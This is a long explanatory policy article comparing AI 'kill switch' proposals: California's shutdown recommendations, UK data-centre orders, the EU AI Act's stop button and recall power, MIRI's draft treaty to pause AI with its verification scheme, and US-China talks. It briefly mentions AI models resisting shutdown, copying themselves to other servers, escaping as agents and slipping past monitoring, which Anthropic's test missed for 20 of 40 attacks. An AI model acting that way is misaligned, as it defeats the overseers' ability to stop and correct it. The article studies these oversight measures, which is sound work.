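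Independent specialists would regularly test the plans, checking, among other things, that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Such tests are of little use if the testers depend on the company's goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The report suggests that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

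Under Newsom's September order, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on a register of AI auditors. A law passed early in 2027 could therefore give the state the power to order a halt before it had enough approved auditors to test the companies' switches.

Unlike an emergency order, the proposed cap on AI that designs its own successors would let the state slow a company's research before any model had misbehaved. To enforce the cap, the state would need to know how much computing power the company was devoting to such work, so the report also recommends that developers disclose this.

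According to the report, shutting down models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult, and a full shutdown should be a last resort. The report covers only catastrophic risk and, as CalMatters notes, leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health.

None of the recommendations is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with it to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's treatment of independent evaluation but, in the response CalMatters reported, took no position on halt orders.

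The federal government might try to block such a law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that proposed overriding state AI laws at odds with federal policy. Cahill (2026), in *AI Legal Watch*, advised companies that state laws remain enforceable until the legal challenges are settled. California has unusual reach because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there. An order to one of them could take effect on servers in other states, because the company controls them remotely. A cloud provider or data-centre owner based outside California would have better grounds for disputing the state's authority.

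### Orders to data centres in the United Kingdom

In Britain, proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let the government order data centres to shut down. The bill itself would bring data centres under the country's cyber-security rules. The amendments also provided for drills and court challenges. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued for the shutdown power, but the government rejected the amendments.

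This approach would give the government legal power to order a compute cutoff, so it could act even if the developer refused or had lost control of the model. The cutoff would still affect the data centre's other customers, and any copies the developer ran abroad would keep running.

Drills would help with some of the practical problems. An operator could practise confirming that an order was genuine, reaching the right engineers and moving hospitals' or banks' workloads to other servers. It could do much of this without cutting anybody's power. A drill might also reveal that the backup generators would start automatically and keep the chips running.

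How useful the power was in an emergency would depend on when a court reviewed the order. If a judge had to approve a shutdown first, a fast-moving attack could be over before the hearing. If the operator could go to court only afterwards, the government could act quickly, but the damage from a mistaken order would already be done. Compensating operators for mistaken orders would make this later review fairer to them.

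### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes both a stop button and a power to remove models. The two provisions apply to different things, and the stop button is not for the government's use.

Article 14 of the Act concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to choose job applicants, assess creditworthiness and manage critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can use a stop button or a similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

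The requirement for a safe state is closer to the rules for industrial machines than to most proposals for AI kill switches. Suddenly cutting off software that helps run a power grid could itself be dangerous, so a safe halt might mean handing control back to a human operator with the last settings still in place.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on what a system is used for, so it doesn't require a stop button for a frontier model as such. If a bank uses such a model to decide who gets a loan, the lending system needs a stop button. The bank's staff could then stop the lending system, but the model would keep serving other customers.

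Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a delay. According to Cahill, the original proposal tied the start to the availability of technical standards and set final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The December 2027 date is for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and the August 2028 one is for AI in regulated products.

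### The Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act creates a power much closer to a halt order. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers outside the EU are also covered if they put their models on the EU market.

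The Commission can also request lesser steps, such as asking a provider to comply with its ordinary duties under the Act, which include documenting the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern about a large-scale risk in the EU, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce that risk. Before making any request, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models then offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

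Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Act sets this penalty for the breach itself, whereas H.R. 9917 sets one for each day of defiance.

The gradual procedure suits a model whose risks emerge over weeks. It would have given Anthropic some of what it said it lacked in June, including a legal basis written for AI models and a chance to propose a remedy before losing its customers. It suits an attack in progress less well, because Article 93 sets no deadline of hours or days for the provider to act, though the Commission could skip the optional dialogue in an urgent case.

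The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to use Article 93 against an unreleased model like the one in the July breach.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 since then. If it did order a withdrawal, the provider would have to stop offering the model in the EU but could keep running it for customers elsewhere.

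## International agreements to pause AI development

The European Commission could take a model off the EU market, but the developer could keep improving it in California or Beijing. Any national shutdown duty or halt order has a similar limit, whereas a pause agreement would bind many states at once.

One argument for an international agreement is that if a company or country pauses alone, its rivals can continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies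 to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

Supporters also argue that the worst danger comes from systems nobody has built yet, especially artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a limit imposed only after proof of danger may come too late. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more intrusive monitoring.

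The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Many AI researchers think this is much less likely. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt.

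### Halting now, preparing to halt, and slowing down

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they didn't, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company that July. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on the technology.

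According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed another statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. MIRI's draft treaty is an attempt to write such a ban. Once in effect, it would stop the training of larger models but let people keep using existing ones. The halt could last for decades.

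A government that rejects an immediate halt might still want to be able to impose one later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI paper, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let the world stop AI development on demand. They think an off switch should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt, and that it would also help against terrorism and conflict between states.

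Much of the off switch needed for an international pause doesn't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for restricting AI and concludes that all of them need substantial control over computing power and most rely on tools at an early stage of development. A plan to prepare now and halt later also doesn't settle who would recognise when to halt. Scher and colleagues oppose waiting for this reason, and because chips become harder to track as they spread.

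In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

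*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went slightly further after the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that he told a podcast "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

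Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, called for slower AI development. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The later steps are harder. US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so companies would probably need government approval to coordinate. An agreed pace might also be harder to check than a halt. Suppose states agreed that nobody could use more than twice the computing power of the previous largest training run until evaluators had tested the model from that previous run. Inspectors would have to measure each run accurately and keep adjusting the limit, whereas under a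 complete halt any large training run would be a violation.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | The member state reports the run to the treaty organisation in advance, with its code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
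| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, unless the treaty organisation authorises an exception, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

The ban would start at 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, far below the frontier. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as many operations. California's SB 1047 set its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making models more capable for the same number of operations.

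An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. A technical body under it would approve training methods and monitor the permitted runs. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, this body could order a pause to that run or a whole class of runs.

Each country would also have to register any connected group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find these clusters, move them into declared sites where necessary, and submit a list of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Private companies could still own their chips and run existing models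 on them.

The 120-day deadline doesn't fit the paper's own timetable. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need about two years to find all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100s. A country could therefore miss the treaty's deadline while trying to comply, and other countries might mistake the delay for cheating.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Neither the United States nor China would stop on the other's word. Verification would have three parts.

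1. **Find the large clusters.** An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat that go with such a site. Inspectors would compare these sites with chipmakers' sales records and visit anything suspicious, including aluminium smelters that could hide a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.
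2. **Confirm what the chips are doing.** The owner would declare each job, and inspectors could run some of the jobs again to check that the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. Large-scale training needs fast connections because the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while inference can manage with slower ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.
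3. **Look for hidden sites.** Governments would use their intelligence services, interview researchers and data-centre technicians, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. On credible evidence, a state could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council calling for one, up to 20 times a year.

The cable test may already be becoming less useful, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate a model's attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary inference. Inspectors would then rely more on declared jobs and repeated calculations, and would need closer access to companies' code.

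A more obvious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so initially either China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. Requests are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. A refusal under MIRI's draft would still arouse suspicion, and both countries could keep spying on each other, but neither could be sure of getting inside a suspected site.

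### A forbidden run on hidden chips

Suppose a group secretly trains a model on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a declared site. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up training. If each achieves half that speed in practice and none fail, the 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

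A larger cluster would reach it sooner. Using the same assumptions, Scher and colleagues compare how long clusters of each size would take with how soon they expect the authorities to register them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Expected registration of clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
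| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The margins are small, and a state that deliberately hid a cluster could delay its discovery. Many of the chips it would need have already been sold. The paper estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the authorities missed 1 per cent of even the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could be used to exceed the limit in 12 days.

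But breaking the limit would not produce a frontier model. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in SB 1047. With today's methods, a secret project of that size would violate the treaty long before it became a serious threat, so the low limit gives other countries time to find it. A state with 100,000 hidden chips could do the same work in under two weeks, so verification has to be much more reliable for large sites than for small ones.

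### Better algorithms and the ban on research

More efficient training methods would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the project with 1,000 chips would need about four months to do what now takes more than three years. After enough years, ordinary consumer computers could be enough.

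The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would keep in contact with researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them.

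This is the least convincing part of the plan. The paper acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new method, and they would not need power lines that a satellite could detect. The draft also assumes, as of August 2025, that existing models cannot advance AI research much by themselves. According to the employees' letter, written less than a year later, leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research. If the companies are right, inspectors would have to monitor the work done by existing models as well as the training of new ones.

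### Enforcement and withdrawal

If a country or company broke the rules, treaty members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project through a cyberattack, seizing its chips or destroying its hardware by military force. These actions would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat had ended, and the Executive Council would review them.

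The same measures could be used against countries that never joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence, but those countries would be unlikely to accept that a training run justified an attack. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the consequences makes them a better deterrent. That may deter a small state, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

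A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to move its registered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to sites the council controlled, or destroy them. A country that left because it wanted to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest three stronger options, which they leave out of the draft. The United States and China could install shutdown switches inside each other's clusters. New chips could need keep-alive licences that several countries must renew. Or members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The switches and licences would enforce a pause agreement through a compute cutoff, and would require each country to let its main rival disable its computers.

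### Who would gain power, and who would lose a lead

The treaty would give the United States and China unusual power over other countries. The two could agree to amend it without the other members' consent, and could decide which countries to add to the council. Monitoring chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government control its citizens.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control between countries and publishing more about how governments use them. Their reply answers the objection only for readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. Barnett and Scher themselves see a medium risk of bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, under their favoured plan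 of an off switch followed by a halt. They rate the other three risks they consider as low for that plan.

Scher and colleagues also accept that the United States would lose some of its advantage over China. If both countries kept to the limits, neither could train a larger model, so the gap between their existing models would mostly remain. But the United States could no longer use its advantage in chips to widen that gap, and China would have less to lose from stopping. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the next generation of AI would make the leading country safer or endanger both.

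### The case against slowing down

President Trump wants to keep the US lead in AI rather than share it with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he opposed new rules that might slow development, though he said US authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed centralised international control of AI.

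David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, argued in August 2025 that the runaway advance feared by supporters of a pause, in which one model improves itself and leaves all the others behind, had not happened. He said the leading companies' models had similar abilities and kept overtaking each other. In his view, this competition prevents any one system or company from becoming dominant, and a pause would interfere with it. His argument is strongest against fears of a sudden takeover by one system and applies less to accidents that several competing companies could each cause.

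Sacks later accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups. His concern for smaller companies has some merit when applied to MIRI's draft, whatever Anthropic's motives. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs about $560,000 under the assumptions above. The ban would cover work that a small company can afford, whereas H.R. 9917's shutdown duty begins at $100 million of computing.

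Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that developers make AI safer by continuing to improve it and working in the open. In January 2026 he complained that constant warnings of disaster discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. Nvidia would lose a great deal from a treaty that could cap chip production, but his argument doesn't depend on the company's financial interest. Engineers have made many technologies safer by using them, finding faults and repairing them.

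MIRI's researchers doubt that learning from failures will work for superintelligence, because humanity might not survive the first serious one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will get a chance to learn. If they do, a long halt would delay useful products and much of the experience needed to make AI safe. Otherwise, that experience would come too late.

### What the United States and China have agreed

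On 25 September, the White House announced two agreements on AI from the summit between Trump and Xi. Their governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

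Neither text, as quoted, contains a limit on training, a register of chips or a promise to pause. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement also did not specify when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. Without such reporting, an American official might learn of an escaped agent only after Chinese engineers had found it.

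A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could explain that the attack was not deliberate and say what the company was doing to stop it. In MIRI's suggested six-stage path to a treaty, secure communication between officials comes in the second stage, and the two countries would negotiate limits on training only in the third. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep developing the technology.

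The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel, and he did not mention any limit on AI development in the remarks Sputnik reported.

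## How the four proposals are confused

A pause agreement would stop the training of new models but leave today's models running, whereas an in-lab shutdown can end a running model without slowing work on its successor. Both are called a kill switch in headlines, speeches and product launches, so people often praise or reject one proposal for reasons that apply only to another.

Four questions help separate the proposals: what would stop, where the stop would act, who would decide to use it, and whether it would come before or after harm.

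### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed safety commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Das (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit* that companies would "add a 'kill switch' to AI". SecurityWeek wrote that companies would have to "hit the kill switch" if they could not reduce severe risks.

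In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. The text doesn't mention a switch, but a company that couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company would set the thresholds, with input from governments and others, and would judge whether a model had crossed them.

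A company could keep this promise without being able to stop a running model quickly. The text comes closest to a shutdown in its promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if the remaining risks are acceptable. That might lead a company to withdraw a model already in use.

*Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) is more careful than its headline suggests. It describes a policy of halting development and points out that the policy had no legal force and no defined thresholds.

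A promise like this could prevent a dangerous model from being built, which a shutdown mechanism can't do. But it is easy to change, because the signatories may revise their approach if they publicly explain why, much as Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause.

### Trump's "little gear"

In April 2026, a Fox Business interviewer asked President Trump whether AI should have something like a kill switch, and he agreed. He did not explain how it would work or who would control it, according to *Donald Trump flags AI risks, says a ‘kill switch’ should exist* (Arora, 2026). But *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (Financial Express, 2026) described the same interview as a proposal for a "government-mandated kill switch", which turned his agreement that a switch should exist into a plan to require one by law.

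Trump returned to the subject in September, saying "we'll have a little gear. Boom", followed by an imaginary complaint about a robot, according to Scribner. On 14 September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). He said in the same post that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to the longer excerpt in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

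Trump can want a way to stop AI and oppose new rules without contradicting himself if he believes the means and the legal power already exist. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The June export order shows that the government can get a company to withdraw a model. But presidential power does not give a company a working shutdown mechanism if it has not built one. A shutdown duty is meant to ensure that companies build one.

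### Clark's brake pedal and kill switch

Jack Clark of Anthropic told the BBC in June 2026 that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", as MyJoyOnline reported. He wanted people to be able to slow AI's progress, which is closer to a pause agreement than to an emergency stop.

In September he spoke to the BBC about shutting systems down. Rai's *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* quotes him asking, "Should you mandate for companies to definitely have a kill switch?" He also asked whether a third party could verify it. He said most major laboratories could already "pull the plug", and that society might eventually want to "pass rules around" this.

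Clark's remarks were more tentative than a demand for mandatory kill switches. According to the summary in *Anthropic’s Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks lawmakers may need to decide. His published remarks do not make clear whether a government could order a company to use its switch, or whether the switch would have to stop training.

A developer could meet the kind of rule Clark raised in September by proving that it can shut down its models, then keep training larger ones without slowing down. Slowing progress, which Clark suggested in June, would also require governments to limit development.

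Mark Beall compares a shutdown duty to a car's brakes, but he expects the duty to speed up AI products, whereas Clark's brake pedal would slow AI down.

### Products that stop one agent

Several security and software companies now sell kill switches for AI agents. JetStream Security announced its AI Kill Switch in July 2026, and CrowdStrike launched a product of the same name in November. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream's product revokes one agent's access rights while the customer's other agents keep working, and the customer can reverse the decision. A customer might use it when an agent has malfunctioned, broken a company rule or spent too much money.

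MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has a similar product called Agent Kill Switch. Scribner explains that an operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account in an emergency. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

These products let a business act without waiting for the model's developer, and the business often knows best what its agents should be doing. But if a fault in one model affected agents at a hundred companies, each company would have to stop its own agents, or the developer would have to stop the model.

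The customer also has to notice the problem. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". An Anthropic test reported by Scribner supports him. Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

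Some of the marketing suggests wider protection. JetStream claims in Help Net Security that the Hugging Face breach shows why every organisation needs a precise kill switch. But the agents in that breach belonged to OpenAI. A switch that revokes the access of a customer's own agents would have helped if OpenAI had used it on its research agents, but probably not if Hugging Face had been the customer.

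JetStream also claims in its announcement that the EU's AI Act "now requires" a way to halt high-risk systems safely, but that rule does not apply yet.

The cases have little in common beyond the name.

| Case | What would stop | Where | Who would decide | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development or release of a model that is too risky | Inside the company | The company | Before |
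| Clark's "brake pedal", June 2026 | Progress towards more capable AI | Across the industry | Governments, through policy | Before |
| Trump's "little gear", September 2026 | Not specified, though his example was a robot | Not specified | "We", presumably the government | Not specified |
| Clark's kill switch, September 2026 | A company's AI systems | In the developer's own systems | The company, with any government role left open | After a system becomes dangerous, possibly before harm |
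| JetStream and CrowdStrike products, July and November 2026 | One agent | In the customer's systems | The customer | After an agent misbehaves, possibly before harm |

### Arguments that fail because of the confusion

**Mistaking the ability to stop for a duty to stop.** Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed the kill-switch debate in an NBC interview. He said that AI systems have not reached the point where they seize computers and "can't be shut down", so the discussion shows "how nontechnical various people are". Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring.

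Gates has a good case for monitoring, since a fault has to be noticed before anyone can stop it. But companies' current ability to shut down their models doesn't oblige them to keep that ability, test it or use it promptly. OpenAI had the ability but was slow to use it after its September alert.

Supporters can make the opposite mistake and assume that a company required by law to have a switch must also use it. Under Kennedy's bill, the company could leave a dangerous model running.

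One confusion is to treat stopping one model as stopping all models. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). Its reason was that a mandatory switch would not prevent people from developing or using dangerous systems elsewhere, according to a Hungarian news report (444, *Kötelezővé tehetnék az AI-rendszerek vészleállítóját az Anthropic társalapítója szerint*, 2026).

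This is a sound reply to anyone who claims that a British law could stop superintelligence everywhere, but it is a weak reason to reject a duty on developers to be able to stop their own models. If a company's model is attacking a hospital, the company can end that attack by stopping the copies it controls, even though other companies' models keep running. Scribner is likewise right that there is "no single plug to pull" for all AI, but OpenAI can still stop a job on its own servers.

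Rand Paul similarly jumps from advanced models to AI in general in his question about prescription software, which Anews quotes. His question is a good reason to define "advanced" carefully, but not to exempt the most powerful models.

**Mistaking inference for training.** The 2024 Seoul commitments cover whether to develop or release a model, while the four capabilities required by the AI Kill Switch Act are for cutting off a finished model and its users. Somebody who had read the headlines from Seoul might miss this difference and argue that the Act is unnecessary because the leading companies have already agreed to a kill switch. But a company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still be slow to shut down a model that turned out to be dangerous after release.

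Supporters can also expect too much of the Act. Giella reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called it a common-sense safeguard and said that frontier AI was becoming harder to control. The Act could help contain a model already in service, but it would not stop the developer from training a more capable one.

Giella mistakes a company's kill switch for a government's, writing that the Act would authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence to step in when an AI system causes harm. The bill gives the last two only an advisory role and leaves the shutdown to the company.

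A reader who pictures a kill switch as a button held by officials might object that hackers could take control of it. Nvidia's warning about kill switches in chips is a serious objection to remote control of hardware, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a shutdown mechanism inside one company's servers, which the company needs anyway to manage its own work.

Officials could still abuse the power to issue orders. The remedy is to limit when they can issue them and to let courts review them. The government would keep its existing powers even if companies had no legal duty to build switches, as the export order on Anthropic's models showed.

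**Confusing an emergency stop with a slower pace.** House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that there should be no moratorium on AI because "China will overlap us". He also warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress hurried to regulate, according to WYSO. The argument has some force against a pause that binds only American companies, but much less against a shutdown duty, because a company could train new models as fast as before once it had built and tested the shutdown mechanism.

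Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said there should be "rules and guardrails" for AI but has called efforts to slow its development an "impossible endeavor", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Somebody with that view could support a legal duty to halt models and oppose an international pause agreement.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Sanders called the AI executives' support for a slower pace "a start". A law that required only an emergency kill switch would not ban superintelligent AI or pause development.

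David Sacks confused one company's pause with a coordinated slowdown. WYSO reports that he told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He was right that a company can pause its own training, as OpenAI had done the month before. But Amodei had also asked for industry-wide coordination, which no company can arrange alone.

### Does the metaphor itself mislead?

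Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the problem is more than careless reporting. Baker told Hall that AI depends on such a complex web of technologies that talking about a single kill switch is "reductive". Baker said the same of a "slowdown", so the criticism applies to pause proposals too.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, would replace the switch with "an ecosystem of actions" that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade an AI system". Degrading a system safely might mean reducing what it can do while a hospital that uses it moves the work elsewhere. Kahana also says that companies "have no prayer" without the right policies, and that they have to decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong.

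Both criticisms are largely right about the technology. The word "switch" suggests one device that works instantly and completely, but stopping an AI system may involve detecting a fault, finding the right computing job, cutting off inference and cancelling passwords. The metaphor also draws attention away from monitoring, which Baker and Kahana both consider essential.

Kennedy defends the phrase as one that people understand. "A kill switch is basically an emergency shut-off," he told the Senate, according to The New York Sun. A voter doesn't need to know what inference is to ask whether a company can stop its model, and a legislator can then work out the details. The AI Kill Switch Act has a crude title, but its text separates four capabilities and mentions slower or partial measures. In California, an order to study kill switches led to recommendations on containment plans, faster incident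 reports and independent tests.

It is hard to know how much the phrase "kill switch" contributed to this, because the Hugging Face breach would have drawn lawmakers' attention anyway. But these examples suggest that a policy with a simple name doesn't have to be crude. "Ecosystem of actions" is a better guide to what a law should contain, though few voters would know what it meant. "Kill switch" does the most harm when a politician or company uses it without explaining what would stop.

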